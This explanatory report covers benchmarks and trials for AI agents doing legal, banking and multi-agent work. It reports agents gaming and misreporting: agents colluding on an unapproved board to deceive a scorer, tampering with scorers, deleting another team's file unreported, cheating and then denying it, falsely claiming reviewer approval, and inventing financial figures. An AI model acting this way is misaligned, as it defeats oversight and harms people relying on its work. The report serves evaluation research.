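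Testing associates would answer much of this. They would need the same files and instructions as the agents, and the judges shouldn't know whose work they were grading. Thomson Reuters estimated six hours per task for its own tasks. At that rate, one attempt at all 120 private tasks would take 720 hours. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so this would cost between $90,000 and $720,000. That's expensive for a research group but not for an $11 billion company. Scoring each draft again after a partner's review would show how much of the gap ordinary supervision closes.

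### Invented citations and the duty to supervise

Courts provide another kind of evidence. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 1,545 on June 4, 2026, and the legal software company Vaquill reported 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States.

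The total has tripled in less than ten months, but it has grown at a steady rate of about five cases a day before and after June. These cases waste a lot of court time, although the counts show no sign that the problem was still accelerating in 2026.

The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without producing fake citations. It also tracks only decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, on beSpacific, quotes Charlotin as saying that this leaves out the "necessarily wider" number of fake citations that courts never wrote about. The database includes people without lawyers, such as a person in California who, according to an entry on Charlotin's site, cited three invented cases and received a warning.

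Lawyers remain responsible for what they file. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require them to supervise junior lawyers and nonlawyer assistance, and lawyers generally apply the same duty to AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state recently changed its court rules to require filings to verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output. *Hallucination-Free*, a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, found that leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though those systems are now old.

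A partner can check whether a case exists in a minute, but checking that a memo hasn't missed a change-of-control clause means reading the contracts, which is much of the work the partner hoped to delegate. The time an agent saves therefore depends heavily on which errors it makes. A firm would learn more from the hours a partner needs to bring each draft up to standard than from the all-pass rate, which counts a draft with one wrong date the same as one with ten missing risks.

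### Beyond the fictional client

LAB's ordinary tasks are also small compared with large deals. In Harvey's separate LAB Diligence tasks, one data room can run to 80 million tokens, and no existing agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey raised this to 60.1% by training a model to divide the reading among several agents, but that is still far below the 96% on ordinary LAB tasks.

A live matter also changes while the lawyer works on it. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 contract tasks that Harvey added in June. In one, the other side has returned a services agreement with new demands. The agent must accept what the parties have already settled, bargain over service credits, reject an unacceptable right to terminate and refer the choice of governing law to a person. This is a good test of whether an agent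 stays within its authority. But each task covers a single round of negotiation, so the other side never responds to what the agent wrote, and the client never changes its instructions.

Harvey's Firm Knowledge tasks also don't require agents to protect client secrets. The tasks use an invented law firm with 46 clients and 266 matters, and agents may search all of its files, according to *Recursa* (2026). Harvey and a partner company trained a model to store some of this material in its weights, which made searches cheaper. A real firm may hold confidential papers from two competitors and have to keep them apart. It would need evidence that an agent working for one client can't reveal or use what it learned from the other. A score for finding the right files doesn't provide that evidence. Harvey used no customer data in this training, so it hasn't yet needed such evidence for the trained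 model.

Errors in contracts may take the longest to appear. A judge can find an invented case within days, but a badly drafted limit on liability may go unread until the parties have a dispute years later. To find faults that no rubric covers, firms would have to record who or what drafted each contract, track agent-drafted contracts alongside similar ones drafted by lawyers, and count the later disputes, corrections and malpractice claims. The most important results for contracts that agents draft in 2026 may not be available until the 2030s.

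## Financial work: BankerToolBench

A financial model is in some ways easier to check than a contract, because its totals have to add up and many of its inputs come from published accounts. But bankers also prepare slides and memos based on the model, and all of these have to be consistent with each other. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work to the standard of a junior investment banker.

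### A merger model for Raytheon

In one task, a managing director wants to suggest to Raytheon's executives that the company buy General Dynamics, another defense contractor. The team is preparing a slide deck, and a vice president asks the agent for the spreadsheet behind it. The spreadsheet must show whether the deal would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share.

The vice president supplies the main assumptions. Raytheon pays 20% more than the current share price, with 60% of the payment in new Raytheon shares and the rest in cash, mostly borrowed. The merged company saves 10% of its combined overheads. The agent has to find the other figures in US regulatory filings and in a data room with share prices, analysts' estimates and accounts for about 690 companies. It is not allowed to search the web.

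In the solution that a human banker wrote, the central calculation is (in millions of dollars and shares)

$$\frac{6{,}591 + 4{,}215 - 1{,}239}{1{,}722} \approx 5.56$$

The first two numbers are the companies' profits. The third is the net cost of the deal, mainly interest on the new debt minus the savings. Dividing by the number of shares after the deal gives earnings of $5.56 per share, 14.5% more than the $4.85 Raytheon earns alone.

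GPT-5.4 got $5.66 and a gain of 15.2%, close enough that the managing director would probably make the same decision. Yet it scored only 54 out of 100. Raytheon's balance sheet in its model was off by $1,802 million because the agent had left out the share of subsidiaries that belongs to other investors. It had also typed in a profit figure where a banker would expect a formula. Bankers constantly change the terms of a deal, and a typed number doesn't update when they do.

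Many of the benchmark's tasks require more than a spreadsheet. Of the 100 tasks, 36 require Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files together, 35 require only a spreadsheet, and one requires a memo in Word.

### What the 502 bankers did

Of the 502 bankers Lau and colleagues consulted, 172 worked on the tasks, for more than 5,700 hours in total. Another 193 rated jobs by how often junior bankers do them and how much harm mistakes cause, 129 answered a survey about AI tools, and eight gave long interviews. The task writers and reviewers averaged 3.4 years of banking experience.

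A task can take a banker up to 21 hours. At least four bankers worked on each task, and the rubrics typically have more than 100 criteria, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. The Raytheon rubric has 167. The criteria cover technical correctness, presentation, instruction-following, consistency, disclosure of risks, and whether a reader can trace each figure.

An AI agent called Gandalf grades the work. It opens the files and runs code, so it can check whether a cell contains a formula. On 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, it agreed with the bankers' consensus 88.2% of the time, while two bankers working separately agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the grader is lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and failed only 6.7% of those they had passed.

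GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 58.1%. If the grader makes errors at the same rates across the whole benchmark, the true share *t* satisfies

$$0.933\,t + 0.186\,(1-t) = 0.581$$

which gives about 53%.

### Nothing ready to send

Bankers rated none of GPT-5.4's work as ready to send to a client. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* overstates how many bankers reviewed the work. The ratings came from 21 bankers, who made 172 assessments of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. More than half said they would use the output as a starting point, which is a fairly good result for drafts that cost very little. In tests with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, a run cost between $1.10 and $2.60 in the two scaffolds with reported costs.

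The bankers rated only AI work, so the zero doesn't show how far the agents are behind a junior banker. The bankers also disagreed about quality. When one gave a piece of work one of the better ratings, a second gave it the same rating less than half the time.

Lau and colleagues used a language model to help classify GPT-5.4's failures:

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | 41% | The agent calculated a merger in Python and pasted the results into a spreadsheet that was supposed to be interactive |
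| Reasoning | 27% | It added cost savings to revenue |
| Giving up on data | 18% | It repeated a failed request for a filing and ignored advice in the error message |
| Invented figures | 13% | It found no filings for a drug company and made up clinical trial results |

The invented trial results are probably the most dangerous of these because a made-up percentage looks like a real one, whereas a banker who opens the spreadsheet will soon notice that it doesn't update.

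The December 2026 revision covers nine models, the newest being GPT-5.4, from March. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a later model, MiniMax M3, at 76.1%. It is the only model listed there, so there is no second score for checking whether the conditions matched those of the original study.

### One changed assumption

Suppose an agent has produced a spreadsheet, slides and a memo for the Raytheon deal, and the vice president then cuts the expected savings from 10% of overheads to 5%. The agent updates the spreadsheet correctly, and the gain in earnings per share falls from 14.5% to about 10%. But it doesn't update the slides or the memo, which still show 14.5%.

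If the rubric has 150 criteria and four of them compare the files, the agent meets the other 146, or 97%. Even if those four have the maximum weight of 10 and the others average 5, the score is about 95%. But nobody could send this package, because Raytheon's finance director would find two answers to the main question and have good reason to doubt all the other numbers. All-pass scoring, which Harvey uses for legal work, would fail it.

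The correction takes a few minutes, but first somebody has to compare the figures across all three files.

One agent in the study made this kind of mistake in a presentation about a company, giving its revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The automatic grader is also weaker on consistency. It passed 22.7% of the consistency criteria that bankers had marked as failed, compared with 13.2% for technical correctness, so the published scores may not reflect some of these errors.

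Formulas keep the figures within a spreadsheet consistent when an input changes. Vals AI's separate benchmark of Excel models requires a change in a core input to carry through the entire model. Slides and memos need a similar link to the spreadsheet, or a program that checks their figures against it before anyone sends the files.

### Why 65% on Finance Agent means something different

Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* in October 2026. This score isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 58.1% on BankerToolBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was tested on both, scored 43.0% on Finance Agent and 53.6% on BankerToolBench.

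Finance Agent gives an answer no credit if it misses a "dealbreaker", an essential fact or number. BankerToolBench gives a model credit for each criterion it meets, even if the balance sheet doesn't balance, so a model can earn more than half the points without producing anything a banker could send.

The tests also differ in what a complete answer requires. One Finance Agent question is whether Centene, a health insurer, owed its customers a rebate for 2020 or 2025. The agent has to find medical costs and premiums in the company's annual reports, divide the costs by the premiums, and compare the result with the legal minimum. Vals AI designed every question to have a single correct answer, so an answer is complete if its facts and arithmetic are right. A banker's spreadsheet also has to be easy to follow and change.

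On Finance Agent, the best model scored 84.8% on questions about company earnings, but the best score for building financial models was 34.5%. Modeling and valuation make up two-thirds of BankerToolBench. Vals AI has since replaced this version of Finance Agent with v2.1.

### Shorter and harder tests

Agents do much better on the investment-banking part of APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in January and reported that the best models completed 27.3% of the 160 banking tasks. By September, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*.

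These tasks are far smaller. Experts estimated that they take 1.36 hours on average, and a typical rubric has about three criteria. Only 17% of the tasks require the agent to create or edit a file. In one of the longer examples, the agent gets a finished merger model, changes two assumptions and reports eight percentages. This resembles the calculation in the middle of the Raytheon task, but the agent doesn't have to build the model or explain it.

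Some of the rise since January may come from changes in the test. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that the public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning effort and the latest tools, which Mercor revised in July. The task writers also tried to make the tasks hard for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which would have lowered those models' scores in January. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain a 44-point rise, and the agents have almost certainly improved a lot.

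Gemini 3.7 Flash met 77.1% of the criteria on average. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 46% of tasks with three criteria each, but it completed 71.3%. It therefore tends to get either all of a task right or all of it wrong, probably because several of the answers come from the same calculation. Errors on Harvey's legal tasks were more scattered.

Reliability across repeated attempts was poor in January. On all APEX-Agents tasks, including those in law and consulting, Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% on a single attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts.

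At the other extreme, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark of eleven fields chosen for their economic value. In November the best model scored 12% overall, and almost every model scored exactly zero on finance. A zero shows that the tasks are too hard for current models, but not which model is closest to doing them or how much one has improved. The results don't contradict those from APEX-Agents, because Kan and colleagues set out to build a test at the limit of what models can do.

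### Newer models on longer deals

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It tested 22 models on 21 tasks that would take a professional 27 hours on average. Agents worked from anonymized records of real deals, and graders looked at both the steps the agents took and the files they produced.

| Test | What the agent usually hands in | How it earns credit | Best result |
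|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, banking | A short answer | By meeting all of about three criteria | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71.3% |
| Finance Agent v2 | A written answer about public companies | By passing weighted checks, with no credit if an essential one fails | Gemini 4 Argon, 65.4% |
| BankerToolBench | A spreadsheet, often with slides | By meeting any of 100 or more weighted criteria | GPT-5.4, 58.1% |
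| DeepFinance | A complete piece of deal analysis | By meeting any of about 84 criteria | GPT-6 Astra, 57.6% |

GPT-6 Astra came first on DeepFinance but 34th on Finance Agent. Gemini 4 Argon led Finance Agent but came eighth on DeepFinance, with 41.4%. The two models ran in different scaffolds on DeepFinance, which may explain some of the difference in rankings. But a bank that chose a model by how well it answers questions about filings could easily choose the wrong one for work on a long deal.

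DeepFinance's most common problem was wrong inputs rather than wrong arithmetic. In a lending task, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but from the wrong measure of its earnings. In another task, they correctly applied the rules for drug royalties to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. One such mistake near the start can make an agent fail dozens of criteria, so a low score may come from only a few bad decisions.

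Agents also found important facts without using them. In an acquisition task, the buyer had the right to choose the closing date, and a different date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several frontier models noticed this right but missed the saving in every attempt. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as handling demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Astra had the top score, so it may well have had better judgment than its competitors, but it could still have missed decisions that an experienced banker would have caught.

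### Figures that reconcile and judgments that don't

A reviewer can compare the profits in the Raytheon model with the companies' filings and check whether the sources of money equal the uses. But no document can confirm that the merged company will save 10% of its overheads, and without those savings the deal would raise earnings per share by about 6% instead of 14.5%. The reviewer can check whether the agent used the assumption correctly, but has to judge separately whether the assumption is sensible.

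This difference affects the grading too. The automatic judge in APEX-Agents agreed with experts on 98.5% of criteria, compared with 88.2% for BankerToolBench's grader. Many criteria in the banking part of APEX-Agents ask for an exact number, so there is little room for disagreement.

A BankerToolBench task on Uber shows what can go wrong when a rubric treats a judgment as a fact. The agent has to value the company as of the end of 2024 by forecasting its cash flows to 2031. The request sets the discount rate at 12% and Uber's value at the end of the forecast at 15 times its operating earnings. It gives no growth rates for revenue or costs.

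| | Human banker | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating earnings in 2024 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Operating earnings in 2031 | $9.8 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Earnings as a share of revenue in 2031 | 14% | 24% |
| Value of the business | $84.5 billion | $174.7 billion |

The rubric requires a value within 5% of the banker's, so Opus failed that criterion. But most of the difference comes from their forecasts. The banker assumed revenue would grow by 7% a year, after growing by 18% in 2024, while Opus's forecast had faster growth and much higher margins. At the share price given in the task, $81.26, Uber's roughly 2.1 billion shares were worth about $170 billion, which is much closer to Opus's figure than to the banker's.

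The market price doesn't prove Opus right, and Opus's work had other serious faults, including a spreadsheet with no formulas. But this criterion mostly measures whether the agent guessed one banker's view of Uber's future. A better test would have ten bankers value the company separately and check whether the agent's figure fell within their range. Graders could then ask whether the agent gave good reasons for its forecast and showed how the value changed under other assumptions.

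micro1's *realm financial* reports a similar division in its own tests of three models. They scored 70% to 80% on treasury and operational finance, but micro1 did not consider them reliable on questions about where a company should invest its capital. It recommends using them for research on those questions, with people making the decisions.

### Evidence from inside banks

Banks are already using AI agents, although agents have not mastered these tests. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes agents taking on work in trading, treasury and wealth management at major US banks. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) counts financial firms among the most aggressive adopters of AI in corporate America. In September OpenAI released ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects GPT-6 Astra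 to company data from suppliers such as PitchBook, according to *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026).

Adoption shows that banks expect to benefit, but it is weak evidence that the work is accurate. Claims about speed are also weak evidence of accuracy. In PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank Points to Proven Returns on AI Investments* (2026), the bank's Denis Roux credits AI with cutting some tasks from two years to three months. To judge that gain, a reader would also need to know how many people worked on the tasks, how many errors they corrected, and whether the bank chose its best examples.

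The bankers whom Lau and colleagues surveyed were less enthusiastic about the tools they had used. Only 10% said that current AI tools met their needs, 78% complained of too many errors, and 66% said the output needed a lot of manual review. The survey predates the models released since spring, so these opinions may be out of date.

A bank could get much stronger evidence from a controlled trial by randomly assigning similar requests to analysts working with or without an agent, then having senior bankers review the results without knowing which ones involved an agent. The bank would count the errors and the hours needed to correct them, separating figures that didn't match their source from assumptions the reviewers rejected. Financial regulators could use the same records to decide where an agent's work needs a second check and where a person has to make the decision.

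## Groups of agents: what would show that they work reliably

When developers divide a large job among several agents, they need to test the group as a whole, even if every agent has done well alone. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make an agent's usual failures more or less frequent and can also cause failures that no agent has when working alone.

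### Common arrangements and where they fail

In one common arrangement, a lead agent splits up the job, gives the parts to worker agents and combines their results. In due diligence, the investigation of a company before somebody buys it, the lead might give the customer contracts to one worker and the leases to another. Each worker has only the information the lead gives it. If the lead leaves out that the buyer plans to close a factory, the worker with the leases has no reason to report the cost of ending the factory's lease early. Two workers may also read the same supplier agreement while none reads its amendment.

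In a chain of specialist agents, one agent might extract the clauses from a document, the next assess the risks and the last write the report. If the first agent drops a clause, the others never see it, and they may treat its guesses as facts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain estimating a probability for a market question. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate.

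An author can also work with reviewers who criticize each draft, but this can lead to false agreement. In another case from the same study, agents criticized one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simulation of civil mediation that showed a similar "surface consensus". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real programming sessions, found agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents.

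For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely read 150 execution traces and defined 14 kinds of failure, such as repeating a finished step, ignoring another agent's input and checking work incorrectly. Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

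The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these to three places where a developer can add checks: the instructions each agent gets, the handovers between agents, and the test for whether the job is finished. The traces came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so they are a poor guide to how often each failure happens now. The list is still useful for deciding what to look for.

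Evaluators have to inspect a group's runs because failures can be easy to miss. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent groups, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. Model judges that examined the same failures also disagreed about the causes.

### Comparisons with one agent on the same budget

A group of agents makes more model calls than one agent, so it may do better just because it uses more compute. A fair test gives the single agent the same amount of compute, which it can use to think for longer or check its own work.

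Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made 260 comparisons of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models and six benchmarks. Keeping prompts and tools the same, they ran each model alone and in four kinds of group: workers that never communicate, workers under a lead agent, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid with a lead agent and some debate.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
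|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, 2025 version (analysts' questions) | 35% | 63% (lead) | 55% (no communication) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (debate) | 56% (no communication) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (debate) | 21% (no communication) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (no communication) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (no communication) | 28% (lead) |
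| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (no communication) |

Across all the groups and benchmarks, the average change from using a group was −0.3%. Finance was the clear exception. A single agent searched news and filings one after another and didn't get far into either. In a group, a lead agent could give regulatory news to one worker, filings to a second and the company's operations to a third.

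In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. When a group did the task, only the third agent did necessary work. The group assigned the first agent to look up the recipe and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Due diligence includes both kinds of job. Agents can read separate contracts in parallel, as in the finance test, but somebody then has to reconcile definitions that differ between contracts, and splitting up that task could easily make it harder.

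Kim and colleagues suggest from these results that, as a rule of thumb, a group helps if one agent alone would succeed less than about 45% of the time. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 cases on the two programming benchmarks. But each comparison on those benchmarks used only 20 tasks, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. If the rule holds, groups should help less as models improve beyond those in the study, the newest of which are from 2025.

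*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in October on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A model played the customer. In the group, a lead agent talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The study covered about 7,950 conversations with six models. In the main analysis, which used four of the models, the group scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent (95% interval 12 to 44). The group did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the study's technical checks and tied in the other.

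The group often reached its text limit, even though that limit was four times the length that was enough for three-quarters of the single agent's conversations. With no limit, the group at best matched the single agent's performance, and when it did, it used 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically used.

The study's main weakness is that the lead agent never saw descriptions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only 25% of the lead's 2,744 orders to change a record exactly as written, and 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist. Instructions were clearly lost between the agents, but a better-designed group would have avoided much of this loss. In a small trial, showing the lead the descriptions raised the share of orders carried out exactly as written to 72%. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this correction, so their result is stronger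 evidence against this group than against groups in general.

Other research mostly supports this. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget but the smallest. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of written skills could come close to a group's performance with much less text, until the library held too many similar skills. Claims about the ideal group size need care. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that text use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but total use rose with every agent added, so groups of eight did not use the least text overall.

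None of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks covers law. Liu and colleagues describe many AI systems for legal work that divide tasks among agents, including one that does due diligence on drugs by pairing a web-browsing agent with a model that looks for invented facts. Harvey's improvement on very large data rooms came from training a model as well as from dividing the reading, so it doesn't show how much the division alone helped. A law firm that wants to measure that would also have to run a single agent.

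### Errors that author and reviewer share

Suppose an author agent gets 10% of its conclusions wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, whatever their kind. The share of wrong conclusions that remain is

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.02$$

Now suppose half of the author's errors are ones that both agents miss, perhaps because they run on the same model and misread a clause in the same way. The reviewer catches 80% of the other half only, which leaves

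$$0.05 + 0.05 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.06$$

The error rate is now 6%, three times the earlier 2%. A second reviewer of the same kind would reduce the 2% to 0.4% but the 6% only to 5.2%. Adding more such reviewers could not bring the 6% below 5%.

Voting has the same limit. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus among agents. If three agents each err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and all three may agree on the wrong answer.

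A reviewer can also do harm by objecting to correct work. Of 1,000 conclusions in the original example, 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 of them. If it also objects to 10% of the 900 correct ones, and the author gives in and changes all 90 to something wrong, the final report has 20 old errors and 90 new ones, so the review has raised the error rate from 10% to 11%.

To measure how much the author and reviewer agents' blind spots overlap, a developer should test the reviewer on errors the author agent has actually made. Errors that people plant may be much easier for the reviewer to notice, because they don't come from a blind spot the two agents share. Using two different models may help, but it isn't certain to. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in web-research groups, debating groups gained only about two points, mostly because of the stronger model. Mixed groups under a lead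 agent did worse than groups made up entirely of the stronger model.

Agents can also fail together because of a problem outside the models, such as a scanned contract with a missing page, a broken search tool or a misleading instruction. Sometimes they influence one another without anyone intending it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark in July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, so their runs should not be counted as independent results.

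### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time sounds dependable, but if its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

A user can't tell from the average alone whether this calculation applies. An agent that averages 90% might have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks and always fail on the tenth. In the first case, any piece of work could be bad. In the second, a firm could find the task that always fails and give it to a person, and the other nine would need much less checking.

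Real agents are usually somewhere in between. In a preliminary run by Yang and Shi, a single Gemini 3 Flash agent attempted 50 airline tasks three times each and succeeded in 80.7% of attempts. It succeeded all three times on 37 tasks (74.0%), compared with the 53% expected if attempts were independent. On the other 13 tasks, it succeeded in only 10 of 39 attempts. A report that gave only the average would not show that all the failures were on those 13 tasks.

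A group may be less consistent than its members because a small change in the lead agent's plan can change every worker's instructions. Testers should therefore repeat the whole job, including the division of work, since repeating only the last step would hide this variation. They should also publish the results for each task.

Reviewers can improve consistency. According to Yang and Shi, a 2026 study by Kang and others found that adding a reviewer that checked actions against the conversation raised by 6 to 12 percentage points the share of airline tasks on which an agent succeeded in all four attempts. But the setups with and without the reviewer didn't have equal budgets, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computing.

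### How many trials are enough

A clean record in a few trials is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* if a system with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
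|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing after each failure until the record looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

The trials must also be independent. Running an agent 59 times on one data room shows how it handles that data room. Even different contracts from one deal resemble one another, since the same lawyers may have drafted them. Suppose a firm tests 300 contracts, 30 from each of ten deals, and the correlation between results from the same deal is 0.1. Statisticians would divide the sample by

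$$1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

which leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent contracts. With no failures, that supports a failure rate below roughly 4%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent contracts would support.

How many trials a firm needs depends on how bad a failure would be. If 5% of reports have a fault that costs $500 to correct, the average cost is $25 per report. If one report in 1,000 misses a $10 million liability, the average cost is $10,000 per report, and ruling out that failure rate takes almost 3,000 reports without such a miss. A firm is unlikely to have that many comparable deals, so it will probably have to keep a human check for the worst errors whatever the test results are.

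A model may also change or become unavailable before a long test ends. Yang and Shi lost access to one version of a model before they had finished testing it, ran the remaining test on a later version, and kept that result out of their main analysis. A firm that collects 299 files over two years while its supplier keeps updating the model will have tested each version on only some of them. It could save a representative set of files and run every new version on them before relying on results from earlier versions.

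### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Failures can be counted this way only if somebody notices them, and the agents can't be relied on to report their own. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

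The last column below is calculated from Gray Swan's rates. It assumes that ten agents in a group each face a task like those in the test and that their behavior is independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that at least one of ten agents cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
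| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | more than 99.9% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A lead agent that checked only whether space had been freed would have recorded a success.

The rates are too uncertain to rank models with similar scores. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

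Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

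False reports also occur in everyday work. The study of 8,600 programming sessions found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions. An agent can only falsely claim success when it has failed, so the rate among failed sessions is higher. If agents failed in 10% of sessions, for example, they misrepresented one failure in five. An honest agent can also report success because it doesn't know it has failed, so its work needs an outside check too.

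### A trial for a due-diligence team

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a group of agents can do due diligence on mid-sized acquisitions. For each of its next 60 such deals, it could, with its clients' consent, give the same data room and instructions separately to the lawyers already working on the deal, the agent group, and a single agent with the same spending limit as the group.

Live deals are useful because the models can't have learned the answers in training and the clients are already paying for the lawyers' review, which serves as the human comparison. The lawyers would finish their report before seeing the agents' work. The partner would then get all three reports before the deal closed, so that the client could benefit from anything the agents found.

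An assistant would put the reports into one format and remove anything that identifies the team. Two lawyers from outside the firm would grade them and also guess which report came from people. If they guessed right much more than a third of the time, the grading wasn't blind. At six hours per report, the two graders would need 2,160 hours in total, probably the largest cost of the trial.

The graders would combine the issues from all three reports, decide which were real and rate each by severity. The firm should define the severity levels beforehand and reserve the top level for problems that could change the price or stop the deal. An all-pass score, like the one Harvey uses, would then apply only to the issues at that level.

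No list of known issues includes those that every team missed, but the overlap between reports gives a rough estimate. If the lawyers find *a* real issues, the agents find *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If the lawyers find 40 issues, the agents find 36, and 32 appear in both reports, the estimated total is 45. Together they found 44, so they probably missed one. The formula assumes that the two teams miss issues independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of clause, the true total is probably higher than 45.

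The firm would also log every human intervention in the agents' work, including how long it took and what it changed, so that the agents don't get credit for an issue that a partner pointed out.

Somebody also has to read the agents' logs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to use software that searches transcripts for cheating. NIST had people confirm each case its own software detected, and warns that the software can still miss some. In this trial, a simple program could compare the statement "we reviewed all contracts" with the list of files the agents opened.

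On 15 of the deals, the group would do the whole job four times from scratch, to show whether it finds the same serious issues each time. The firm would keep the models, instructions and tools the same throughout the trial.

If the group missed no serious issue in any of the 60 deals, the firm could be 95% confident that it misses one in fewer than 5% of similar deals. The trial would be too small to prove the group better than the lawyers. Telling a 5% rate of serious misses from a 10% rate would take about 430 deals per team if each team had different deals. Giving all the teams the same deals would reduce that number, but probably not to 60.

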